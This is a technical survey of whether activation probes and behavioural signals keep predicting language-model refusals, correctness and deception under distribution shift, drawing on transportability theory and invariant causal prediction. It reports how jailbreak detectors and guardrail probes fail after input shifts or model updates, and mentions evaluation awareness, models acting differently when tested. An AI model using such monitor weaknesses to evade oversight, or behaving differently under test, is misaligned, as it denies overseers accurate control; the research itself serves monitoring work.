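# Which interpretability signals keep predicting model behaviour when the deployment distribution shifts

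## What is predicted, from which signals, and what can shift

People who deploy a large language model often want to predict something about its output, such as whether it will refuse a request, answer correctly, or mislead the user. They use a signal, which is any quantity they can read from the model or its output that correlates with the outcome. They fit the signal on one set of examples, the source distribution, and rely on it for another, the target distribution, which is usually the traffic of a live product. The two sets differ, which is called distribution shift, and a signal that predicted well on the source may predict badly on the target.

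Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would comply or refuse, using its internal state at the end of the prompt, before it began to respond. On prompts from WildJailbreak, a public benchmark of malicious and harmless requests, the classifier's confidence passed a preset cutoff for 83% of prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were right. Their guarantee on the error rate assumes that the prompts used to set the cutoff and later prompts are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same pool), which is not true of users' messages.

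In a closely related task, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained classifiers of the same form to separate jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, from ordinary prompts. They set the alarm threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ordinary prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the collection of chats. This was partly because other Dolly prompts had been used in training as examples of harmless text, so Dolly prompts scored lower than real messages and the threshold came out too low. Resetting it on real users' prompts reduced false alarms, but the share of jailbreaks caught, averaged over twelve families of attack, also fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

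### Signals from inside and outside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after every layer the model holds a long list of numbers for that token, its activation or hidden state. Each layer adds to this list instead of replacing it. In the notation of Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, the state of token $t$ after layer $l$ is

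$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term is the output of a small feed-forward network. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those at the prompt's last token are the first that can reflect the whole prompt.

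A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The usual kind is linear and has the logistic form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones. An operator who needs a yes or a no adds a threshold $\tau$ and raises an alarm when $p > \tau$. Probes are cheap, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out, because the model computes the activations anyway.

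Two probes trained on the same labels in the same model can give quite different signals if they read activations a few tokens apart. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared probes in 15 models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. Harm scores from the end of the instruction were largely independent of whether that particular model went on to refuse, while scores from just before the reply tracked whether it refused.

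Behavioural signals need no access to the internals. An operator can give the conversation to a second language model with a prompt asking whether it is harmful, or go by the model's written reasoning or its results on earlier tests. Other behavioural signals come from output probabilities. (These are a borderline case, since the model computes them from its last activation, but they describe the output.) Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used three to predict whether a medical answer is correct:

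- Token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.
- Self-consistency, the share of repeated random samples that agree with the model's most likely answer.
- P(True), for which the experimenter asks the model whether the answer is correct and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

For refusals, an even simpler quantity is the total probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal opener such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". One can also ask the model to forecast whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), the high-confidence forecasts of the well-calibrated models covered 85% of cases and were 98.3% accurate.

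### Three different things to predict

The cleanest target is the model's own next output, because the model, the complete input and the sampling settings together determine whether it will refuse, or how probable a refusal is if it samples at random. The measured refusal rate still depends on what counts as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate for GPT-5 mini of 32.8% when searching for stock phrases and 20.9% when judging the outcome, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against 11.5%. Some refusals that users see also come from outside the model. On one hard set of harmless prompts, the provider's separate filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A probe on the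 model's activations has no access to the filter's decision.

Whether an output is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. An answer to "who is the prime minister?" can be right in March and wrong in April even if the model's weights haven't changed. Ashok and May ran into this limit when probes that forecast refusals well could not forecast whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. They attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge that the forecast would need.

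Labels such as "deceptive" or "harmful" depend on a person or a grading model applying a definition, and definitions vary. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 completions that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. It is also easy to mistake an interpreted label for a behavioural one. On the 11,000 evaluation prompts in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the model answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. If a developer trains a probe on harm labels and uses it to forecast refusals, the labels and the refusals already differ before the distribution shifts.

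### What can shift

The most familiar shift is in the inputs. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-3-27b to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probe was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful prompts, it classed every prompt as harmless, for an accuracy of 0.0%.

A probe can become worse at predicting a model's behaviour when the inputs change, even if the model and the probe stay the same. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the full prompt determines whether it refuses, and that relationship cannot shift. But a probe reduces the prompt to one number, and very different prompts can share a number. Suppose 100 benchmark prompts score 0.9. The model refuses 90 of them, which ask for weapons instructions, and answers the other 10, which are chemistry homework, so a score of 0.9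 goes with a refusal 90% of the time. If users send the same two kinds of prompt in the opposite proportion, that figure falls to 10%.

The rate of positives can change too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, and 59.7 to 98.4% of those in the suites of harmful requests. Refusal rates also drift in real use. In the chat logs behind *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, the overall rate tripled during the collection period. Label shift is the case where positives become more or less common but the examples within each class keep the same distribution. Real drift like that in the logs probably combines label shift with a change in the inputs.

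A change of context, from a test to real use, is also a change of inputs, since whatever gives a test away is somewhere in the text that the model receives. It needs separate treatment because the model's behaviour may change even though the task does not. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to tell that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion aroused by the task from suspicion aroused by the environment. If the same tasks turn up in deployment, task-driven suspicion will too, and the test remains a fair sample. Suspicion aroused by an artificial-looking test environment does not carry over in this way, so it can make the test unrepresentative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) show how much the choice of test matters in *Predicting LLM Safety Before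 Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Finally, the model can change while the signal stays fixed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes and then updated the models they monitored. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused a large drop in the probes' ability to rank examples in 1.9% of the combinations tested. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, caused a large drop in 43%.

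### What it means for a signal to remain valid

A signal can stay useful in one sense but not in another, so "still works" needs a definition. One sense is how well the signal ranks examples, which is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

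Scores are calibrated when they match the actual probability of a positive, so about 80% of cases that score near 0.8 should be positive. Expected calibration error sorts cases into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its actual share of positives, weighting each bin by its size. Researchers generally regard values below 0.05 as good.

An operator who uses a signal as an alarm cares most about error rates at a threshold $\tau$. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that score above $\tau$, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that do. To report "recall at a 1% false positive rate", the evaluator picks $\tau$ so that 1% of negatives exceed it and then measures recall. If the evaluator picks $\tau$ on source data and keeps it for target data, the measured error rates are the ones the operator will actually get. Choosing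 $\tau$ again on target data instead shows what the signal could achieve after retuning.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a probe can rank prompts about as well after a model update as before, even when its old threshold no longer works. They froze a probe and its threshold, then replaced the underlying model with a newer release. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The explanation is that if an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts now score above the old threshold.

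A detector can also have high AUROC but poor recall even without an update. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 against a family of attacks that append an optimised suffix to the request. It caught only 11.4% of these attacks at the threshold meant to give 5% false positives. Loosening the threshold slightly raised the realised false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, and the detector then caught 100% of the attacks. The attack scores were clustered just below the original threshold, which barely affects AUROC because it averages over all possible thresholds.

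Calibration is often the weakest of the three. In the medical experiments, Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook prose and tested them on the same statements rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes and casual chat. AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, from 0.775. The scale of the scores was much less stable. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Calibration error was at least 0.19 in every condition, including the training style, so the probes were poorly calibrated even before the shift. Pure label shift can break good calibration. It leaves AUROC, recall and the false positive rate unchanged, but a score of 0.8 no longer means an 80% chance of a positive, and when positives become rare most alarms may be false. A signal can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, if it gives every case the overall rate of positives.

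### Causal graphs, conditional independence and intervention

To predict which signals will keep predicting behaviour after the distribution shifts, we need an explanation of why a signal is associated with an outcome. A causal graph is a diagram of such an explanation. Each point is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, some from before its knowledge cutoff and some from after. The model refused 147 of them, all from after the cutoff. A question's date therefore influences refusal, and it is also likely to leave some trace in the activations, so a probe could separate refusals from wrong answers just by detecting recent questions. To guard against this, the study repeated the comparison using only the 393 recent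 questions that the model had refused or got wrong.

Restricting attention to cases that share a value is called conditioning. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is fixed, neither carries any further information about the other. With $R$ for refusal, $S$ for the probe's score and $D$ for the date group,

$$P(R \mid S, D) = P(R \mid D), \quad \text{written } R \perp S \mid D$$

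If the probe detected only the date group, its score would be no better than guessing among recent questions. Mishra and colleagues used the same idea to distinguish a judgment about harm from a plan to refuse. A score that reflects only the request should not help predict whether a particular model refuses it, once the request's harm label and the share of other models that refuse it are known.

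The graph determines which independences to expect:

- In a chain, $A \to B \to C$, conditioning on $B$ breaks the association between $A$ and $C$.
- In a fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, conditioning on the common cause $B$ does the same. The question's date is a common cause of this kind.
- In a collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the two causes start out independent, and conditioning on their common effect $B$ creates an association. Suppose a conversation enters a review log if either the probe fires or the user complains. Within the log, conversations without a complaint must be ones where the probe fired, so the two go together negatively even if they are unrelated in the full traffic. Datasets assembled by filtering can contain associations of this sort, and a probe trained on them will learn them.

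Conditioning only selects among existing cases, whereas an intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. $P(R \mid do(A = a))$ is the probability of refusal when an experimenter forces the activation $A$ to the value $a$, while $P(R \mid A = a)$ is the probability among cases where $A$ happened to have that value. The two can differ widely. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) instructed a model to withhold an answer. A linear decoder recovered the answer every time from the activation at the token where the model went on to refuse, though the model never gave it. Being able to decode the answer tells us little about what caused the output. To find that out, experimenters overwrite activations and check whether the output changes.

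A causal graph can also represent distribution shift. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it. A shift changes some mechanisms but not others, and transportability theory marks the changed ones with selection variables. Invariant causal prediction uses several datasets, called environments, to look for a set of features $X$ with $R \perp E \mid X$, where $R$ is whether the model refuses and $E$ is the environment. Given those features, knowing which dataset an example came from doesn't help predict whether the model refuses.

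## Transportability theory: when a predictor carries over to a new distribution

Transportability theory grew out of a question about medical trials. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment $X$ on an outcome $Y$ in each age group $Z$. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average, but they can't repeat the trial there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, open with this case. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and average them over New York's ages. With an asterisk for the target,

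$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

This is a transport formula. The first factor comes from the trial, and the second needs only a count of New Yorkers by age.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency correlates with age but has no effect of its own on treatment or outcome, and its distribution differs between the cities. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the average effect carries over unchanged. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency because they are older, the researchers have to adjust for age. Whether to adjust therefore depends on which mechanism differs between the cities, and no statistical test on the recorded data can determine that, because the data can be identical in both cases.

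An operator who moves a probe from a benchmark to live traffic has a similar problem. Scores may fall because users make fewer dangerous requests, in which case the probe may be working well, or because users phrase dangerous requests differently from the benchmark, in which case the probe is missing them.

### Selection diagrams and the transport criterion

Pearl and Bareinboim represent the suspected differences between source and target in the causal graph. They add selection variables, written $S$, and draw an arrow from $S$ to each variable whose mechanism or unobserved causes may differ, which gives a selection diagram. Switching from source to target then means conditioning on a different value of $S$.

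Each missing arrow is an assumption that a mechanism is the same in the source and the target. Pearl and Bareinboim's rule in *External Validity* (2014) is to draw an arrow whenever a mechanism might differ. Someone who can't rule out a difference for any variable has to draw arrows into all of them, and then nothing learned in the source can be used in the target.

For a predictor, the question is whether $P(Y \mid Z)$, the distribution of the outcome given the features $Z$, is the same in both places. It is if $Z$ separates $Y$ from $S$ in the diagram:

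$$Y \perp S \mid Z \;\Rightarrow\; P^*(Y \mid Z) = P(Y \mid Z)$$

Checking this requires tracing every path between $S$ and $Y$, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The criterion holds if every path is blocked under the rules for chains, forks and colliders once $Z$ is fixed. Fixing an effect of a collider opens a path, just as fixing the collider does.

The converse also holds. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* that if even one path stays open, two possible targets fit both the diagram and the source data but have different values of $P^*(Y \mid Z)$, so more source data cannot reveal which target is the real one.

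### A worked example

Here is an invented case. $C$ is whether a prompt asks for something dangerous, $Y$ is whether the model refuses, and $B$ is whether the prompt has wording typical of jailbreak attempts. Half of all prompts are dangerous. The model refuses 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. In the source, $B$ matches $C$ 95% of the time. In the target it matches 50% of the time, because ordinary users have picked up the wording and attackers have dropped it. The selection diagram is

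$$S \rightarrow B \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

Conditioning on $C$ blocks the only path from $S$ to $Y$, so $P(Y \mid C)$ carries over. Conditioning on $B$ alone opens that path because $B$ is a collider, so $P(Y \mid B)$ changes. Predicting a refusal whenever $B$ is present is right with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ in the source and $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50$ in the target.

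| Predict refusal from | Source | Target, $S$ points at $B$ | Target, $S$ points at $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ itself | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| A reading of $C$ that is wrong 10% of the time | 82% | 82% | 58% |
| $B$ | 86% | 50% | 59% |

The middle row is closer to a real probe, which never measures the concept perfectly. If a probe could measure $C$ perfectly, adding $B$ would do no harm, because $B$ adds no information about refusals once $C$ is known. When the probe has only an imperfect reading of $C$, the most accurate rule in the source is to follow $B$ whenever the two disagree. This rule raises accuracy by four percentage points in the source and lowers it by 32 in the target. The developer could not detect this problem from the source data, because $B$ is the better predictor there.

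In the last column, the wording is the same as in the source but the model has changed, so $S$ points at $Y$. The new version refuses 30% of dangerous prompts instead of 90%, and still refuses 10% of other prompts. No set of features can block an arrow directly from $S$ to $Y$. The accuracy of predicting from $C$ falls to 60%, which is worse than always predicting that the model will answer (80%). Relying on the true cause of refusals protects against changes elsewhere in the graph, but not against a change in how the model responds to that cause.

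### Repairing a predictor with target data

A predictor that fails the criterion can sometimes be repaired without collecting new outcomes. In the example, the only mechanism that changed is the one that produces $B$, so

$$P^*(Y \mid B) = \sum_c P(Y \mid c)\, P^*(c \mid B)$$

The operator can reuse the refusal rates from the source and needs only a sample of target prompts labelled for $C$ and $B$, without observing any refusals in the target. Given $B = 1$, the formula correctly moves the predicted chance of refusal from 86% to 50%. The chance given $B = 0$ is now 50% too, so although reweighting restores calibration, the cue no longer helps predict which prompts the model will refuse.

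The predictor carries over better when only the frequency of $C$ changes. If dangerous prompts fall from 50% to 20% of traffic, $S$ points at $C$, and $P(Y \mid C)$ still carries over. The expected refusal rate then falls from 50% to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 26\%$.

Pearl and Bareinboim call this kind of repair observational transportability, where the aim is to re-measure as few variables as possible. They argue that the task needs a causal diagram even though it is purely statistical. A change in one mechanism alters the distribution of everything downstream of it, so comparing source and target data shows that something changed but not which mechanism.

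### When there are only bounds

The available data and assumptions often don't determine how well a predictor will do in the target, but they may still limit how badly it can do. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) call a quantity partially transportable if it has an upper bound that holds in every target consistent with the source data and the selection diagram. When the quantity is a classifier's error rate, the bound is the classifier's worst-case error across those targets.

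If the cue $B$ matches $C$ in a share $m$ of target prompts, predicting refusals from $B$ is correct with probability $0.1 + 0.8m$. An operator who knows nothing about $m$ can only bound the accuracy between 10% and 90%. An operator who has reason to believe that $m$ is at least 70% can expect an accuracy of at least 66%.

For larger graphs, finding the worst-case target error requires a search. If one binary variable causes another, the effect can depend on the cause in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to the cause, or the opposite of the cause. Any causal model of the pair therefore behaves like a set of probabilities over these four functions and the values of the cause. The search maximises the target error over these probabilities, while requiring them to reproduce the source data and agree on the shared mechanisms. The number of functions grows very quickly with the number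 of causes, so Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks with shared parameters for larger problems.

Their paper also includes a simulation that contradicts the common advice to predict from causes. The outcome depends on ten binary causes and hidden noise. One classifier uses the causes plus a variable $W$ that reveals the noise, one uses only the causes, and one uses only $Z$, an effect of the outcome that usually matches it. $W$ becomes unreliable between the sources and the target.

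| Classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome, $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is stable but mediocre, because its inputs carry no information about the noise. The predictor based on an effect does much better, since the simulation was set up so that the mechanism producing $Z$ is the same everywhere. If an arrow from $S$ to $Z$ were added, the effect-based predictor would lose its guarantee, while the causal predictor would keep it.

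### A selection diagram for a frozen language model

No one seems to have published a selection diagram of a probe. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) comes closest, with a selection diagram for the relation between gender pronouns and the rest of the text in a model's training data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether transportability criteria could predict where an edit to a model will generalise. The following argument is therefore derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

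Let $X$ be the complete prompt, $A_\ell$ the activations of layer $\ell$ at every token of the prompt, and $Y_1$ the first token of the reply. In a standard transformer each layer reads only the output of the layer below, so everything that affects $Y_1$ has to pass through $A_\ell$. Suppose the weights and sampling settings are frozen and only the inputs shift. Then $S$ points at $X$ and nowhere else:

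$$S \rightarrow X \rightarrow A_\ell \rightarrow Y_1$$

This is a chain, and conditioning on $A_\ell$ blocks it. So $P(Y_1 \mid A_\ell)$ is the same under every input distribution, including languages, topics and attacks that nobody has tested. We don't need an experiment to establish this, because the remaining layers are a fixed function.

Conditioning on the prompt $X$ blocks the same path as conditioning on the activations, so $P(Y_1 \mid X)$ can't change either. If activations predict behaviour under shift better than text does, the reason therefore has to be practical. The relation between activations and output may be simpler, and so easier to learn correctly from limited examples.

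The guarantee also doesn't extend to an actual probe, which keeps only the score $q = w \cdot h + b$, usually from a single token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that moving the activation in any direction perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. In the diagram, $q$ is a side branch from $A_\ell$, so conditioning on it leaves the path from $S$ to $Y_1$ open, and the refusal rate at a given score can change with the distribution.

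Jalaldoust and Bareinboim work through a simple version of this problem, in which a label depends on several binary features and only the distribution of the features shifts. The full list of features predicts the label equally well everywhere, but the number of features present does not. With two features, for example, the label might be positive 90% of the time when only the first is present and 10% of the time when only the second is. Among cases with exactly one feature, the positive rate could then be anywhere between 10% and 90%, depending on how common each type of case is in the target.

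The total does carry over if the features have random real-valued weights instead of equal ones, because each combination of features then gives a different total, which identifies the features exactly. A probe's score may also be unique to each prompt, but this helps little in practice because the logistic curve and the alarm threshold treat prompts with similar scores alike, however else the prompts differ.

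Limited training data is a separate problem. $P(Y_1 \mid A_\ell)$ is fixed at every value of $A_\ell$, but the developer learns about it only near the values in the training set. With 500 tokens and 4,000 numbers per token, $A_\ell$ has two million numbers, while a probe's training set might have a few thousand prompts. The theorems assume that every combination of values has some probability of occurring in the source, and no such dataset comes close to satisfying this. A linear probe also approximates a curved relation with a straight one, and the best approximation depends on where the training examples lie, so the fitted weights would change with the input distribution even though the underlying relation doesn't.

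*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that how a probe reads activations affects how well it transfers. A standard probe trained on MATH (competition problems) and tested on GSM8K (school word problems) in the same model had an AUROC of 0.630. A probe that described activations relative to a set of anchor examples reached 0.753. Since the model and the shift were the same for both, at least part of the standard probe's weakness came from how it read the activations, not from information missing from them.

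The derivation covers only the first token, whereas refusing is a property of the whole reply. When the model processes its own first token, the lower layers attend to the prompt's activations in those layers, which bypasses $A_\ell$. If $A_\ell$ uniquely identifies the prompt, it still determines the distribution of the whole reply, but the graph alone doesn't guarantee this. Conditioning on the prompt's activations in all layers does guarantee that the distribution is fixed. The gap between the first token and the full reply can be large, as it was for GPT-5 mini.

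When the outcome is correctness or deception, some of its causes lie outside the network. For correctness, the diagram needs an arrow from the state of the world to the outcome. If the facts change after training, $S$ points to the state of the world, and conditioning on activations cannot block that path. For a label of "deceptive", the diagram needs arrows from the grader's definition and, under most definitions, from what the user already knows. Perfect access to the model's internals would not remove these arrows.

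### Predicting an effect and inferring a cause

A probe that forecasts a refusal predicts in the direction of causation, from activation to output. A probe that detects whether a request came from someone with harmful intent predicts in the opposite direction, from activation to a property that helped produce the prompt. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls the first kind of prediction causal and the second anticausal, and argues that knowing the causal structure helps to show which learning methods can work on a problem.

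The argument rests on the principle of independent mechanisms, which *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) applies to text. Under this principle, the process that generates a cause and the process that turns it into an effect generally share no information, so one can change without the other. For example, if the same respondent receives questions from different people, how they answer a given question should not change. Inferring a cause from its effect involves both processes, because the probability of a cause given its effect depends on how common the cause was to begin with.

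In the selection diagram, let $C$ be the user's intent:

$$S \rightarrow C \rightarrow X \rightarrow A_\ell \rightarrow Y_1$$

When harmful intent $C$ becomes rarer, $P(Y_1 \mid A_\ell)$ stays the same, but $P(C \mid A_\ell)$ changes because $S$ points directly at $C$, with no activation between them. Suppose a probe fires on 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If half of the requests are harmful, 95% of alarms are correct, but if 1% are harmful, only 16% of alarms are correct, although the probe and the model haven't changed.

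An operator can correct for this particular shift with Bayes' rule, which here acts as another transport formula:

$$P^*(c \mid q) = \frac{P(q \mid c)\, P^*(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(q \mid c')\, P^*(c')}$$

Correcting for a changed base rate requires an estimate of how common harmful requests are in the target distribution. It also relies on the strong assumption of pure label shift. The probe that classed every HarmBench prompt as harmless would have failed at any base rate.

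The causal direction between text and label can depend on how the labels were collected. In Jin and colleagues' example of intent classification, predicting the intention is anticausal if the writer states it before writing the text, but causal if other people label the text after reading it, because the text then causes the label. The same goes for harm labels. If annotators read only the prompt and always apply the same rule, their label depends on the text alone, and its relation to the text won't shift with the mix of users. That label may not be what the operator wants to know, though, since a student and a poisoner can send the same chemistry question.

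Jin and colleagues also looked at 30 published studies of domain adaptation, in which researchers adapt a model to a new distribution, and found the results consistent with an advantage for causal tasks. This support is modest because the studies weren't a controlled comparison. Jin and colleagues also note that the independence of mechanisms may not always hold in practice.

In the literature on probes, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites Schölkopf and colleagues for the view that predictors relying on causally upstream features may be more robust to shifts. Predicting from causes is a good default when nobody knows which mechanisms will shift, but the simulation with $W$ and $Z$ shows that an effect can be a better predictor if its relationship to the target is close and stable.

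### Behavioural signals in the same graph

Behavioural signals fit in the same diagram, and their positions vary as much as those of activation-based signals. In each case below, the weights are frozen and only the inputs shift.

| Signal | Position in the graph | Why its relation to refusal can change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusal opener | Direct cause of the first token | Some openers lead into an answer, and how many do depends on the prompts |
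| Rating by a second model that reads the prompt | Effect of the prompt, off the path to the reply | Prompts with the same rating can have different refusal rates |
| Written reasoning before the reply | Between prompt and reply, but the model also reads the prompt directly | The same reasoning can lead to different replies to different prompts |
| Answer to a follow-up question | Effect of the reply, and usually of the prompt | Refusals become more or less common, or new prompts change how the model answers |
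| Results on earlier tests | Shares a cause with the reply: the weights | The test prompts may not resemble the new ones |

Output probabilities have the best guarantee of carrying over to a new distribution. If the model samples from its unmodified distribution and puts a total probability of 0.7 on refusal openers, it will begin with one 70% of the time, whatever the prompts are. No probe of the same event can be better calibrated. But the guarantee covers only the opener, and a response can begin with a refusal opener and still comply, or refuse without one.

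Adding the model's answer to a follow-up question can make a predictor unreliable under a shift it would otherwise have survived. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example with a chain $W \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$, in which each variable copies the previous one with a 20% chance of error. When $W$ and $Z$ are both 1, $Y$ is 1 about 94% of the time. If the target distribution inverts the mechanism for $Z$, $Y$ is 1 only half the time for the same values of $W$ and $Z$. $W$ alone predicts $Y$ correctly 80% of the time in both distributions. For a language model, $W$ could be the type of request, $Y$ whether the reply was honest, and $Z$ the model's later answer about its honesty. Adding $Z$ could then hurt the prediction if the model answers such questions differently in deployment.

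None of this implies that activation-based signals are better as a class than behavioural ones. A probe's score and a second model's rating both summarise the prompt and leave the path from $S$ to the reply open, so the choice between them is empirical.

### What if nobody knows the graph?

The main objection to transportability theory is that someone has to supply the diagram. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, write that selection diagrams require knowing both the full graph and the location of the shifts, which rules them out in complex domains. Pearl and Bareinboim concede much of this, saying that their method needs enough background knowledge to tell, at least qualitatively, where two populations may differ, and that such knowledge may be only partly available. They reply that the alternative is to make the same assumptions without stating them. Two diagrams can fit the same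 data perfectly but give different answers about whether a result carries over, so anyone who uses only the data is implicitly choosing between them.

Subbaswamy and Saria try to learn as much of the graph as possible. They pool datasets from several environments, add the environment as a variable, and use conditional independence tests to find a partial graph in which the direction of some arrows is undetermined. The user then declares which mechanisms may shift. They count a predictor as stable only if it is stable in every complete graph that fits the partial one. They tested this on predicting hospital mortality, where there are named variables to put in a graph. Their search goes through all subsets of features, so it would be infeasible for thousands of activation coordinates unless these were first reduced to a short list.

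Another option is to collect a few labelled examples from the target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) treats the graph as a "structured prior" that may be wrong. One of its methods drops the graph, builds many candidate predictors from mechanisms learned on source data, and picks the one that does best on the target examples. The penalty for not knowing the graph shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of target examples, and grows with the number of steps in the target's mechanism. For an operator who can label some live traffic, this may be more realistic than justifying a graph. The approach fails for behaviour so rare that a small sample contains no positives.

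Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from those decisions. This limits how far learning systems can generalise without causal knowledge by exploiting other regularities. The theorem concerns agents that change their policy to suit each shift, and it assumes that the best policy depends on the environment. A frozen probe applies the same rule everywhere, so the theorem doesn't show that a robust probe must encode a causal model.

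For language models, the objection applies to only part of the graph. The path from prompt to output is known exactly because it is the program the operator runs. The uncertain parts are what produces the prompts and how an output gets its label. An operator with data from several sources can also skip the graph and look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every source. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that this test is valid if, among other conditions, every mechanism that is stable across the sources stays stable in the target.

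## Invariant causal prediction: finding stable features from several environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, showed how differences between data sources can reveal what causes an outcome. An outcome's direct causes, taken together, predict it in the same way in every source, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. Most other sets of features predict it differently from one source to the next. The method, invariant causal prediction, looks for the sets whose relation to the outcome doesn't change:

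1. Collect data from at least two environments. Nobody has to know what differs between them.
2. For every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty one, test whether the outcome $Y$ has the same distribution given $X_S$ in every environment, that is, whether $Y \perp E \mid X_S$.
3. Discard each subset that the test rejects at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
4. Report only the features that appear in all the remaining subsets.

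A quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the prediction errors in each environment with those in the others. If the mean or variance of the errors differs by more than chance would explain, the subset fails.

If $S^*$ is the true set of direct causes and $\hat S$ is the set the method reports, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof is that the true set passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside it, no matter how many other subsets the analyst tests.

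The guarantee only limits false causes, so the method may miss real ones or report none. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of causal system. Their method kept the chance of naming a false cause at or below 5%, while every competing method's error rate reached 40% or more. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the systems, while a competing method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

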